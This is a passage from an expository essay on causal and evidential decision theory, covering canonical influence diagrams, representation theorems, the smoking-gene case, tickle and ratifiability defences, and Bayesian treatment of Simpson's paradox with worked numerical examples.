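In Pearl's graph, every dependence between two variables needs a causal explanation, whereas the decision-based definition requires one only for dependencies that the agent's decisions affect. If the doctor cannot change genotype, Heckerman and Shachter see little point in asking whether it causes recovery or accompanies something else that does.

This also reduces the number of probabilities to specify. Suppose that genotype, like the other variables, has two values. The canonical diagram needs one probability for the genotype and three for each mapping variable under each genotype, which makes 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. If genotype counts as a direct cause of both taking the drug and recovering, each mapping has two inputs and 2⁴ = 16 possible values, so the total is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of canonical form,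 because a planner that needs only interventional probabilities could use ordinary probability tables on Pearl's graph, which require just 1 + 4 + 4 = 9.

In fact the doctor can manage with less than either diagram. Heckerman and Shachter concede that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions, and say that canonical form is for counterfactual questions. An invented population shows the difference. Suppose 60% of patients follow advice, 10% always take the drug and 30% never do. Independently of this, the drug helps 50%, another 20% recover either way, and 30% recover in neither case. The chance of recovery is then

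- 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55 if the doctor recommends the drug
- 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25 if the doctor advises against it

so the doctor should recommend it. Now take a patient who received the recommendation, took the drug and recovered. Would this patient have recovered if the doctor had advised against it? Such patients make up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the population. Those who would have recovered anyway make up 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.19, so the answer is yes with probability 0.19/0.49, or about 0.39.

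Suppose the drug instead helps 70% of the population, harms 20% and makes no difference to the other 10%, who stay ill. The two chances of recovery are still 0.55 and 0.25, and no trial of the recommendation could distinguish the two populations. But the counterfactual probability drops to 0.07/0.49, or about 0.14. This difference matters to a court deciding whether the doctor's advice saved the patient, but a planner choosing a recommendation can ignore it.

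Mapping variables also help an agent decide whether to gather information. Before deciding, a smoker cannot find out whether they will live to 65, since that may depend on the decision, but a test might reveal how their lungs would react to smoke. In the earlier example, the best choice was smoking, which scored 8.5. A smoker who knew their response function would quit only if quitting would save them, and could expect 0.55 × 13 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.20 × 3 = 10.25. No test is therefore worth more than the difference, 1.75. This bound depends on the exact mix of response functions, but to value a particular test the smoker needs only the chances of survival under each act after each result.

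The doctor can ignore genotype once the figures 0.55 and 0.25 are known. But if a planner must estimate such figures from other people's choices, genotype may be a confounder, and it would then matter even though nobody can change it.

### The reply to Pearl

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Dana Mackenzie argue that people and machines need causal reasoning to make decisions and explain them. In *Why did they do that?*, Shachter and Heckerman fully agree, but add that an agent must also be able to identify its alternatives and have preferences among outcomes. Pearl gives the example of someone who is about to quit a job and wonders whether they should. Shachter and Heckerman do not see how causal analysis could answer that question without information about what else the person could do and what they want.

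Their point that an ideal intervention may not be among the available alternatives is more interesting for planners. A patient would like do(disease = false) with no side effects, but no doctor can offer it. In *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, Shachter and Heckerman (2010) give the example of a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. An engineer who models the upgrade as an intervention on the old bugs alone will overrate it. They also describe a company that chooses its stock after seeing a forecast of demand. Setting the forecast to "highest demand" would be worthless, because the forecast would then carry no information about demand. The company should want to change the mapping variable, which describes how the forecast depends on demand. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses influence diagrams and the value of controlling a variable to predict how machine-learning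 systems will behave when trained to optimise an objective.

### Reading a causal model off preferences

Savage inferred an agent's probabilities from its preferences, and several researchers have tried to infer its causal model in the same way.

In *Causality: a Decision-Theoretic Foundation*, Schenone (2020) gives Savage's agent an additional choice, a policy that fixes some variables and leaves the rest to nature. After choosing a policy, the agent bets on the variables left to nature, and these bets reveal its beliefs under that policy. One variable causes a second if changing the first, while holding all other variables fixed by intervention, changes the agent's beliefs about the second.

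Schenone assumes that the agent maximises expected utility after every policy, that its tastes don't depend on the policy, that every state has positive probability, and that no confounder is missing from the list of variables. There are then three axioms:

- Causes do not run in a circle.
- If one observes or sets some of a variable's causes, the remaining causes are still informative about it.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent given the causes of both.

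A causal graph represents an agent's preferences if and only if they satisfy these axioms, and the graph is unique. A fourth axiom requires that once the agent knows the values of all the causes of a variable, it makes no difference whether the agent observed those values or set them. Adding this axiom is equivalent to requiring that the agent's beliefs after each policy match the interventional probabilities of a model in Pearl's form. For instance, if ability and education are the only causes of earnings, the agent's beliefs about earnings must be the same whether it set the values of both or observed them.

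The argument here depends heavily on the assumption about missing confounders. Schenone lets the modeller include a variable for an unknown influence, but that doesn't provide any data about it.

Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, start from preferences over interventions and conditional interventions, such as "if growth is high, raise the interest rate; otherwise keep it low". In their example, a central bank values high employment at 2 and high inflation at −1. A high rate keeps inflation low, but it also lowers employment if growth is weak. If growth is strong with probability p, a high rate has an expected utility of 2p and a low rate has 1, so the high rate is better than the low rate when p exceeds ½. The conditional plan has an expected utility of 1 + p, which is at least as good as either.

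To work backwards from choices to the model, one asks whether the bank is indifferent between setting a high rate and setting a high rate while also forcing inflation to be low. If it cares about inflation, indifference shows that it expects the high rate to lower inflation anyway. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences satisfy five axioms if and only if some causal model, probability function and utility function represent them. Besides a technical condition that gives expected utility its additive form, the axioms require that

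- the agent is certain of the causal equations
- every intervention has a definite result
- setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing
- influence does not run in a circle

The model need not be unique, because an agent that doesn't care whether a variable is 1 or 2 may never reveal which value it expects. A stronger version of the axiom about definite results rules out such cases, and it holds exactly when the preferences identify the model in every context the agent considers possible.

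Although the equations are assumed to be certain, one can represent doubt about an equation by adding a variable that switches it on or off, much as Savage added states for the cook's doubts about rotten eggs. The restriction to a single step is a more serious limitation for a planner, and Halpern and Piermont leave sequences of interventions to future work.

Dewey (2012) wrote *A Representation Theorem for Decisions about Causal Models* with artificial general intelligence in mind. The "submodel hypothesis" is that agents should use *submodels*, which are causal models after an intervention, to work out what would happen if they acted differently. Dewey proves that, under four conditions, any preference between acts is consistent with some utility function over submodels.

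Like Savage's theorem, these results don't guarantee that the agent's beliefs are true. A central bank that wrongly believes high interest rates cause inflation can satisfy all of Halpern and Piermont's axioms, and one could infer its mistaken model from its choices.

### Does the definition presuppose causation?

To judge whether recovery is unresponsive to the recommendation, the doctor must know whether the patient would have had the same outcome under different advice. A critic can object that this is already a causal question. Heckerman and Shachter explicitly assume that such questions are "easily answered" and report that, in their experience, decision makers are comfortable answering them.

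Heckerman and Shachter also have a reply within Savage's framework, where a state and an act together determine the outcome. X[s, d₁] and X[s, d₂] are entries for the same state under two different acts. The agent performs at most one of these acts, so filling in both entries already requires saying what would happen under an act the agent does not perform. The definition of unresponsiveness only compares the two entries.

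Heckerman and Shachter's proposal seems right but limited. It shows that someone who accepts Savage's table cannot consistently reject causal notions as obscure, because the table contains them. But it doesn't reduce causation to anything non-causal, and it inherits the difficulty about chancy acts such as flipping a coin.

In *Rational Decision Theory*, Armendt considers a related objection to causal decision theory, that an agent must judge which states its acts cannot influence before it can apply the theory. He replies by giving conditions for identifying suitable states from the agent's preferences. This works for an agent that already has sensible preferences among its acts, but those preferences depend on what the agent thinks the acts will do.

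The doctor can say what would happen under other advice because of long experience with drugs and patients. A newly built planner lacks this experience, and the definitions don't explain how to acquire it. Heckerman and Shachter deliberately consider only one-off decisions, not repeated experiments. They note that one could extend the framework by assuming exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. What happened to earlier patients could then inform the doctor's beliefs about the next one.

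## The smoking gene: when an act is a sign of a state it does not cause

Records of past cases can show how often an outcome followed an act, but the act may have been only a sign of the outcome. In 1959 the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smokers might get more lung cancer because a gene both inclines people to smoke and makes them prone to cancer. Smoking does cause cancer, but decision theorists still use Fisher's hypothesis as an example, and the version below assumes that smoking is harmless.

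| | Carriers of the gene | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Smoke | 80% | 20% |
| Get cancer | 40% | 5% |

Half the population smokes, and 80% of smokers carry the gene, compared with 20% of non-smokers. So

- P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33
- P(cancer | not smoke) = 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12

If someone makes a person smoke, or stops them, whether that person smokes is no longer evidence about the gene. Both interventional probabilities are therefore 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225.

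Suppose someone knows everything in the table but not whether they have the gene, and values smoking at +5 and cancer at −100.

| | Using P(cancer \| act) | Using P(cancer \| do(act)) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 5 − 33 = −28 | 5 − 22.5 = −17.5 |
| Don't smoke | −12 | −22.5 |

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the first column, so this person should abstain. Causal decision theory ranks them by the second, so they should smoke. The causal theorist can add that a carrier scores −35 by smoking and −40 by abstaining, while anyone else scores 0 and −5. Smoking is five points better in either case, so the person doesn't need a genetic test to know it is better. An evidential agent gives up the pleasure of smoking, and would sacrifice up to 16 more points to avoid it, although abstaining does nothing for its health.

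### Two ways to write the causal rule

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, develop Stalnaker's proposal and weight each outcome by the probability of the conditional a > o:

U(a) = Σₒ P(a > o) u(o)

They call this quantity the act's utility and reserve "value" for Jeffrey's. Because smoking is harmless, anyone who would get cancer if they smoked would also get it if they didn't, so P(smoke > cancer) and P(not smoke > cancer) are both 0.225.

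Lewis and Skyrms instead weight each hypothesis K by its probability P(K), as in the formula for states that describe chances. For Lewis, each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Two hypotheses are enough here, that the person has the gene and that they don't. Smoking then scores 0.5 × (−35) + 0.5 × 0 = −17.5 and abstaining scores 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × (−5) = −22.5, as before. Replacing P(K) with P(K | a) gives Jeffrey's formula. The disagreement is only about whether to give the gene hypothesis a weight of 0.8 when evaluating smoking and 0.2 when evaluating abstaining, or 0.5 both times.

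In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow proves that the two causal formulas agree if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. They can differ when there is no such fact, as with the unflipped coin. Gibbard and Harper's formula may then give the same score, 0, to refusing a ticket that pays $1 on heads and to buying it for $100.

"If … would" statements also do not always follow causation. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to make a first and only visit to the zoo. If he went today, it would have been true a year ago that he was one year away from going, yet today's visit doesn't cause anything that happened last year. Someone might similarly say, "If I were to smoke, I would turn out to have the gene." Dorst argues that when act and state match in all the nearby possible worlds,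 Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the same answer as evidential decision theory. The usual response is to stipulate a reading that holds fixed whatever the act does not influence, as Skyrms did. Like imaging, this relies on causal knowledge the agent already has.

### Does choosing count as intervening?

Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of this dispute is misplaced. They propose that both camps can use Jeffrey's formula and differ over whether to condition on the act itself or on an intervention that brings it about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes their view that the camps disagree about "the causal processes at work" but not about "normative principles".

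We can add a variable I to the graph, with an arrow into smoking, to represent something that makes the person smoke or not smoke regardless of the gene. By the rules of causal graphs, I is independent of the gene, so conditioning on I gives a 0.225 probability of cancer, while conditioning on smoking alone gives 0.33. A person should smoke if they think their decision overrides the gene's influence, and abstain if they think the gene influences the decision.

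An agent might also be unsure whether its choice is an intervention. Let r be its probability that it is, and assume that neither smoking nor abstaining is evidence about this. Smoking then scores −28 + 10.5r and abstaining scores −12 − 10.5r, so smoking is better if r is above roughly 0.76.

The proposal is attractive because it turns a dispute about rationality into a question about how a particular agent works. Wolfgang Schwarz raises three objections to it in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*.

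The first is that there may be no intervention to condition on. An intervention needs a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes in the model. If the gene and the rest of a person's make-up completely determine whether they smoke, no such cause exists, but the person still has a decision to make. Schwarz points out that robots also face decisions, and many people study decision theory in order to program them, though almost nobody thinks robots have the kind of free will that escapes prior causes. The intervention could instead be hypothetical, like Heckerman and Shachter's set decisions, but then the agent would no longer be conditioning on something it thinks might happen, so it would not be following Jeffrey's rule.

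Even where an act has independent causes, they can be unsuitable for evaluating a choice. Schwarz imagines random electromagnetic fluctuations in the muscles that occasionally produce one act or the other. These technically count as interventions because they break the correlation between the act and its usual causes. But the agent does not control them, and they do not depend on what it believes or wants, so it would be odd to judge a choice by supposing that such a fluctuation caused the act.

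The last objection, which Schwarz takes from Reuben Stern, is the most damaging. In a causal graph, an intervention is independent of whatever it does not affect, but only according to the objective chances. An agent that is unsure of those chances may still treat the two as correlated. Suppose it is certain that smoking is harmless and divides its belief equally between two hypotheses. Under the first, the chance that it intervenes to smoke and the chance that it gets cancer are both 0.9, and under the second, both are 0.1. Within each hypothesis, the two events are independent. But if the agent intervenes to smoke, its probability for the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its probability of cancer rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that conditions on the intervention will therefore avoid smoking because of a correlation it knows to be spurious.

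Stern's original remedy was to return to the formula of Lewis and Skyrms, using causal models as the hypotheses and conditioning on do(a) only within each model. The models are weighted by the agent's present probabilities, so the act cannot change the weights. Schwarz at first thought that this made interventions redundant, because if "I have the gene" and "I don't have the gene" are separate hypotheses, ordinary conditioning within each gives a cancer probability of 0.40 with the gene and 0.05 without it, whatever the person does.

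In *IDT again*, Schwarz withdraws this suggestion after a conversation with Stern. Textbook causal models may not contain superfluous arrows. In a model where everyone has the gene, deleting the arrow from gene to smoking would change no probability, so the model breaks this rule. If we must therefore use a single model in which half the population has the gene, conditioning on smoking gives 0.33 again. This looks like a problem for treating textbook graphs as dependency hypotheses. It does not affect Lewis and Skyrms's formula, because "I have the gene" is a valid hypothesis whether or not we can draw it as a separate graph.

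In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern tries another way to rescue Glymour and Meek's idea. On this view, an agent making a genuine choice is certain of the chances that it will choose each option. In the example above, both hypotheses would then have to give the same chance of intervening to smoke, so the intervention would no longer be evidence for either, and the probability of cancer would stay at 0.5.

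This does not help when the agent already knows something about the effects of its choice. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* gives the example of a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Suppose that one baby in ten has a certain genetic condition, and that babies are underweight if and only if they have it or their mothers smoke. If she doesn't smoke, the baby must have the condition. If she does, the probability is only 0.1. So even if smoking is an intervention, it seems to be strong evidence that the baby lacks the condition, though it cannot change the baby's genes. To block this inference, Stern proposes a new way of updating on such evidence, in which the agent conditions on an intervention that makes the baby underweight rather than on the low weight itself. To justify this, Stern suggests requiring that every option have the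 same chance of being chosen, which is a demanding condition because habits make some options more likely than others.

### The tickle defence

Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply, without appealing to interventions, that a person making a decision knows more about themselves than population statistics show. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a common cause such as a gene influences a rational choice through the agent's beliefs and desires, which the agent knows. If the gene produces a craving, or "tickle", the person can notice it before deciding. Smoking then provides no further evidence of the gene.

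Suppose 90% of carriers and 10% of other people have the craving, and the gene affects smoking only through the craving. If 87.5% of people with the craving smoke and 12.5% of people without it do, then 80% of carriers and 20% of other people smoke, as in the original table. Nine in ten people with the craving are carriers, so their probability of cancer is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.365 whether or not they smoke. For them, smoking scores −31.5 and abstaining scores −36.5. For people without the craving, the probability of cancer is 0.085, and the scores are −3.5 and −8.5. Under both the evidential and causal rules, everyone who knows whether they have the craving should therefore smoke.

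The craving is said to *screen off* the gene from the act, meaning that once one knows about the craving, the act carries no extra information about the gene. This fails if the gene also influences the choice in another way, such as by making people impulsive. It also fails if everyone with the craving smokes, because P(cancer | craving, not smoke) would then involve dividing by zero and be undefined under the usual definition.

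*Decision Theory Without Luminosity* argues that nobody can introspect well enough to distinguish two degrees of belief that differ only in the ninth decimal place. Errors that small would rarely matter to a smoker, but larger ones can. Suppose people judge correctly whether they have the craving 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the gene and to whether they smoke. Someone who thinks they have the craving then has a 0.36 probability of cancer given that they smoke and 0.24 given that they don't. This difference is worth about 12 points, more than the pleasure of smoking, so the evidential rule again recommends abstaining. For the two rules to agree, people's judgments would have to be correct about 97% of the time.

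According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis and John Pollock objected that decision theory should also advise agents who lack such self-knowledge or who don't choose on the basis of their beliefs and desires. Paul Horwich added that even an agent who knows its beliefs and desires may not know how they produce its choice. Eells responded with a version in which the agent keeps updating as it deliberates, but Howard Sobel argued that this doesn't secure agreement in every case, and that when evidential theory gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reasons. Simon Huttegger has since worked out how deliberation can lead the two theories to agree in Newcomb's problem, where someone has predicted the agent's choice. He notes that the theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

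To use the tickle defence, a planner would need to observe whatever internal state the common cause acts through, such as the scores it gave its options before it acted. It would also need reason to believe that the common cause does not influence the act in any other way. Observing the state does not establish this, and statistics about other agents may not include that state.

### Ratifiability

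Jeffrey's own remedy, in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), was to have the agent condition on its final decision. An option is *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent has decided on it, no other option has a higher expected utility. This requires treating the decision and the act as separate events, so that the agent can ask what would happen if it decided to smoke and then didn't.

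Suppose the gene influences what people decide, and people nearly always do what they have decided. Someone who has decided to smoke has a cancer probability of about 0.33. If slips between decision and act are unrelated to the gene, that probability is the same whether or not they actually smoke. Smoking then scores −28 and abstaining −33, so smoking is ratifiable. Someone who has decided to abstain has a cancer probability of about 0.12, so abstaining scores −12 and smoking −7. That person would prefer to smoke, so abstaining is not ratifiable. Smoking is the only ratifiable option, although Jeffrey's original rule prefers abstaining.

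This result depends on the assumption that slips are unrelated to the gene. If only carriers light a cigarette after deciding not to, then smoking after such a decision is a sure sign of the gene and scores 5 − 40 = −35. Abstaining still scores about −12, so it becomes ratifiable. A planner that uses the test must therefore be able to observe its decision separately from its action, and know that whatever makes the two differ is unrelated to the outcome.

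### Ahmed's counterattack

Other evidential theorists do not try to reproduce every causal verdict. The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that causal decision theory gives the wrong answer in some cases. In one of his examples, an agent who believes the past determines everything must choose between two bets on the same proposition, that the distant past determined the agent would take the second bet.

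| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | +10 | −1 |
| Second bet | +1 | −10 |

Causal decision theory recommends the first bet because the agent cannot affect the distant past, and the first bet pays 9 more whatever the past was. But taking the first bet shows that the proposition is false, so anyone who takes it is certain to lose 1, while anyone who takes the second is certain to gain 1.

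This example is harder for the causal theorist than the smoking gene is for the evidential theorist, because more self-knowledge will not remove the correlation. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* argues that Ahmed's examples support evidential theory and Newcomb cases support causal theory, so we need a new account to get all of them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry replies that Ahmed's objections rely on controversial principles, including one about sequences of choices. On the more common view, an agent directly controls only its present choice, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is.

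Ahmed's bets give little reason to use evidential theory for the smoking decision. In the bets, the correlation between act and state follows logically from determinism and holds for every agent in every circumstance. The correlation in the smoking table reflects how a certain population came to smoke, and it may not hold for someone who chooses differently.

### When doing nothing is best

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, offers an argument against evidential theory that doesn't depend on common causes. Your computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes. There is no repair shop nearby and you have no technical skill. You should leave it alone, for two reasons:

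- Leaving it alone will not change the probability that it works.
- Interfering with it will lower that probability.

Vassend gives a simple model of such a system. A hidden setting U is about equally likely to be in either of two positions. A visible part X usually matches U, say 90% of the time, and the machine works only when they match. If you force X into either position, you break its connection with U, and the machine works with probability 0.5. If you go to see a film instead, it works with probability 0.9. On the causal theory, going to the film leaves the graph and its probabilities as they were, while forcing X changes them, so both reasons are true.

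Vassend argues that both reasons cannot hold in evidential theory. The first would have to be written as P(works | film) = P(works), and the second as P(works | force X) < P(works) for either position of X. But P(works) is a weighted average of the probabilities of working given each act. If one of these equalled the average and the others were below it, the average would be lower than itself. The argument requires only that agents' beliefs be consistent with some assignment of probabilities to their own acts, not that agents actually make such an assignment.

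The proof has a gap when the probability of an act that interferes is zero, because it multiplies each inequality by that probability, which turns "less than" into "equal to". Vassend treats conditional probabilities as basic, so they are defined even for acts with zero probability. An agent who is certain of seeing the film can therefore accept both reasons without contradiction. The argument does work for any agent who gives interference a positive probability, which presumably includes most people who are still deciding.

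For such an agent, an evidential theorist can reject the first reason and say that going to see the film raises the probability that the machine works. If the agent gives the film a probability of 0.8 and each way of forcing X 0.1, then P(works) is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and P(works | film) is 0.9. Vassend considers this reply but thinks it has an unacceptable consequence. A computer that has malfunctioned about once every three weeks should have a probability of about 2/3 of getting through next week, but on the evidential view one could not infer that probability from the record alone and would first have to consider how likely one was to meddle.

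That drawback seems minor. The record comes from weeks in which nobody meddled with the computer, so 2/3 is a good estimate of P(works | leave alone), which an evidential agent uses to decide. Someone who might take a screwdriver to their computer should be less confident that it will work next week. Vassend is right that evidential theory has no separate baseline for a system considered apart from the agent's acts, but an agent can choose correctly without one by comparing 0.9 with 0.5.

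Vassend also discusses the objection that evidential theory is only a theory of which acts are rational and need not take a position on either reason. He answers that people often lack the probabilities needed to calculate expected utility and have to rely on inferences like the one about the computer, so a complete theory should explain those inferences. Still, an evidential agent can also reason, without exact figures, that the machine is more likely to work if left alone than if tampered with.

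Vassend's response to another objection is more persuasive. The objection is that evidential theory gives the right answer about the computer if we add the agent's act to the graph as a variable and define the probabilities given each act to equal the results of intervening. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* argues more generally that the probabilities after an intervention can be regarded as certain conditional probabilities. Vassend replies that if evidential theorists may choose their conditional probabilities in this way, they could equally well have set P(cancer | smoke) to 0.225 at the start, without needing cravings or ratifiability, and the difference between the theories would disappear.

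An agent could use 0.225 instead of 0.33 in Jeffrey's formula and make the same choice as a causal theorist, but it would need a reason for the substitution. Counts of smokers and cancer cases do not provide one, because they would be the same if there were no gene and smoking itself raised the risk of cancer from 0.12 to 0.33, in which case the person should not smoke.

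## Choosing a treatment from patient records with ordinary probability

When counts of smokers and cancer cases are not enough to decide whether to smoke, researchers disagree about whether the fault lies with the data or with probability theory itself. The dispute was unusually blunt in *LINK*, an online discussion of an interview in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that intelligence is in some ways all about prediction. Ilya Shpitser, who works on causal inference, answered that "prediction cannot solve causal problems", and later that statistical models cannot solve them either.

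In the example, patients who receive a drug die more often than other patients. The drug may be killing them, or doctors may be giving it to the patients who were already sickest.

The sceptics' best reply was that no method can solve this problem without additional information, and that with it the problem becomes one of prediction again. If the records include each patient's health, and some healthy patients took the drug while some sick ones went without, an analyst can estimate the chance of survival from health and drug together. Shpitser's best point was that the analyst needs some principle for deciding which factors to include, and so "will need causal assumptions somewhere." Health is an obvious candidate, but other factors may matter too.

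The disagreement was partly about terminology. Shpitser defined a causal model as a set of probability distributions over *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen under each intervention, and reserved "statistical model" for distributions over the observed variables alone. Under these definitions, the claim about statistical models is plainly true. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute the entire debate to this narrow use of "statistical", and note that Pearl later preferred to contrast causal concepts with "associational" ones.

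*Causal Inference Isn't Special* (Fernández-Loría, 2025) describes causal inference as using data from one domain to make predictions about another. In Shpitser's example, the data come from patients whom doctors selected for the drug, and the predictions are for patients who receive it whether or not doctors would have selected them. This description is helpful, but something still has to connect the two domains.

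### One table, two answers

In *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, Lattimore and Rohde (2019) use invented records of 850 patients to test whether ordinary probability can guide the choice of treatment. The patients fall into two groups, and some in each group received the treatment.

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 50 of 200 recovered (0.25) | 180 of 360 recovered (0.50) |
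| Group 1 | 200 of 250 recovered (0.80) | 36 of 40 recovered (0.90) |
| Everyone | 250 of 450 recovered (0.56) | 216 of 400 recovered (0.54) |

Treated patients did better in both groups, yet slightly worse overall. This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined. The reversal happens because group 0 has low recovery rates and contains 90% of the treated patients but only 44% of the untreated ones.

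To choose one treatment for everybody, we need to know why the treated patients are mostly in group 0. Lattimore and Rohde leave the groups unnamed, but a story makes the two possibilities easier to follow. Suppose first that group 0 consists of patients who were severely ill on arrival, and that doctors treated 64% of them but only 14% of the mild cases. Severity is then a confounder. Treating everyone would not change how many patients arrive severely ill, so we should weight the two groups by their shares of all 850 patients, 560 and 290:

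- P(recover | do(treat)) = (560/850) × 0.50 + (290/850) × 0.90 = 0.636
- P(recover | do(not treat)) = (560/850) × 0.25 + (290/850) × 0.80 = 0.438

Everyone should be treated. Suppose instead that the groups record blood pressure a week after treatment, with high pressure in group 0, and that nothing else influenced who got the treatment. The treatment helps patients at any given blood pressure, but it also raises blood pressure, so only 10% of treated patients end up in the favourable group, compared with 56% of untreated patients. The raw rates correctly include this harm because the treatment causes it. The interventional probabilities are 0.540 with treatment and 0.556 without, so nobody should be treated.

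An analyst who adjusted for blood pressure in the second story would estimate the treatment's effect as if it could not change blood pressure. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the similar example of prostaglandin, a substance in the body through which aspirin acts. A model that fixes prostaglandin levels regardless of the dose removes the main way aspirin shortens a headache.

The 850 records are the same in both stories, so no statistical test on them can tell us which story is true. In fact, there are six ways of drawing arrows between three variables so that every pair is connected and there are no loops, and all six fit any joint distribution whatever. For this table they yield three different answers:

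| Arrows | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Group causes treatment, and both cause recovery (one graph) | 0.636 | 0.438 |
| Treatment causes both group and recovery (two graphs) | 0.540 | 0.556 |
| Recovery causes treatment (three graphs) | 0.548 | 0.548 |

In the last row, setting the treatment has no effect on recovery, so the recovery rate is that of all the patients, 466 out of 850.

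Dates would help a lot. If every patient received the treatment before recovering, the last row is impossible. A measurement taken before the decision to treat cannot be a result of the treatment, and one taken afterwards cannot have influenced the decision. But Mlodozeniec and colleagues warn that an unrecorded variable may still have influenced both the decision and a later measurement, and dates cannot rule that out.

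### Putting both worlds into one model

Lattimore and Rohde's main contribution is a general recipe for building the kind of two-world model that Mlodozeniec and colleagues later used for aspirin. It starts from a causal graph and a proposed intervention, and has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph for the recorded patients, repeating it once for each patient.
2. Give every variable its own parameters, which specify its probabilities given its direct causes.
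3. Draw a second copy of the graph for a new patient whose treatment somebody sets. Remove the arrows into the treatment.
4. Make the two copies share all their parameters except those that governed who got treated.

The result is an ordinary probability model with more variables. In the story about severity, its parameters are γ, the share of patients with mild illness; φ, the chance of treatment at each level of severity; and ψ, the chance of recovery for each combination of treatment and severity. The probabilities for the recorded patients depend on all three, but those for the new patient depend only on γ and ψ, because the doctors' habits no longer determine the treatment.

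From here on the calculation is the standard Bayesian one. We begin with a prior distribution over the parameters, update it on the records with Bayes' rule, and average the new patient's chance of recovery over the updated distribution. With θ standing for all the parameters and t* for the treatment we set,

P(recover | records, t*) = ∫ P(recover | θ, t*) P(θ | records) dθ

Lattimore and Rohde use uniform priors, which treat every value of a parameter between 0 and 1 as equally likely in advance. Each parameter's expected value is then its observed frequency after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so 36 out of 40 for treated patients with mild illness becomes 37 out of 42. For the severity story, the estimates are 0.630 with treatment and 0.439 without, compared with 0.636 and 0.438 from the raw frequencies. For the blood pressure story, they are 0.539 and 0.555, compared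 with 0.540 and 0.556. The differences come from the priors and disappear as the number of patients grows.

The same model can evaluate a policy, which is what a planner usually needs to do. Step 3 then gives the new patient's treatment its own rule instead of a fixed value. If the treatment is scarce and the hospital gives it only to severe cases, the recovery rate predicted from the raw frequencies is (560/850) × 0.50 + (290/850) × 0.80 = 0.602, nearly as high as the rate for treating everyone.

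Pearl's *do-calculus* reaches the same formulas by another route. It consists of three rules that use the graph to simplify expressions containing do(…). One rule says when an observation is irrelevant and can be dropped, one says when setting a variable is equivalent to observing it, and one says when setting a variable makes no difference. For the severity story, we start from

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_z P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t))

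where z is severity. Once we know the severity, setting the treatment is equivalent to observing it, so the first factor becomes P(y | t, z). Setting the treatment does not affect severity, so the second factor becomes P(z). What remains contains no do(…), and we can estimate it from the records. Mlodozeniec and colleagues stress that the three rules follow from ordinary probability theory and the definition of an intervention on a graph, so the do-calculus cannot prove anything that those two together cannot.

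The two methods agree because the recipe takes a causal graph as its input and its third step deletes the same arrows that do(t) deletes. If we reverse an arrow before step 3, the graph may fit the records just as well but give a different answer, as the two stories show. Rohde (2022), in *Causal Inference, is just Inference*, argues that Bayesian conditioning handles everything in a single step, with no separate causal stage after the statistical one. That is right about the calculation, but somebody must first make the causal assumptions by deciding which parameters the two copies share.

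The Bayesian version has an advantage in small samples. Suppose only four patients with mild illness had received the treatment and all four recovered. The raw frequency would give an estimated recovery probability of 1, which is surely too confident, while a uniform prior gives 5/6.

### When the confounder is hidden

Now suppose that the hospital never recorded severity. We have only the bottom row of the table, and the recovery rate if everyone is treated depends on a number that the records do not contain. Let x be the recovery rate that the 450 untreated patients would have had with treatment, and v the rate that the 400 treated patients would have had without it. Then

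- P(recover | do(treat)) = (400/850) × 0.54 + (450/850) × x
- P(recover | do(not treat)) = (450/850) × 0.556 + (400/850) × v

In the first story, the severity records imply that x is 0.72 and v is about 0.31. Without those records, x and v could each be anywhere between 0 and 1. The recovery rate could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.78 if everyone is treated, and from 0.29 to 0.76 if nobody is. More records without severity would not narrow either range.

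An interventional probability is *identifiable* if one can compute it from the causal graph and the probabilities of the observed variables alone. Here it is not identifiable, so no sequence of do-calculus steps will remove the do(…). A Bayesian can still get an answer by using a prior that covers x and v, but two Bayesians who agree about every record may then choose differently. One who has no idea about either value, and expects both to be 0.5, will predict recovery rates of 0.519 with treatment and 0.529 without, and will decide against treating. Another who suspects that doctors treated the sickest patients might expect x to be 0.7 and v to be 0.3, predict recovery rates of 0.625 with treatment and 0.435 without, and treat everybody.

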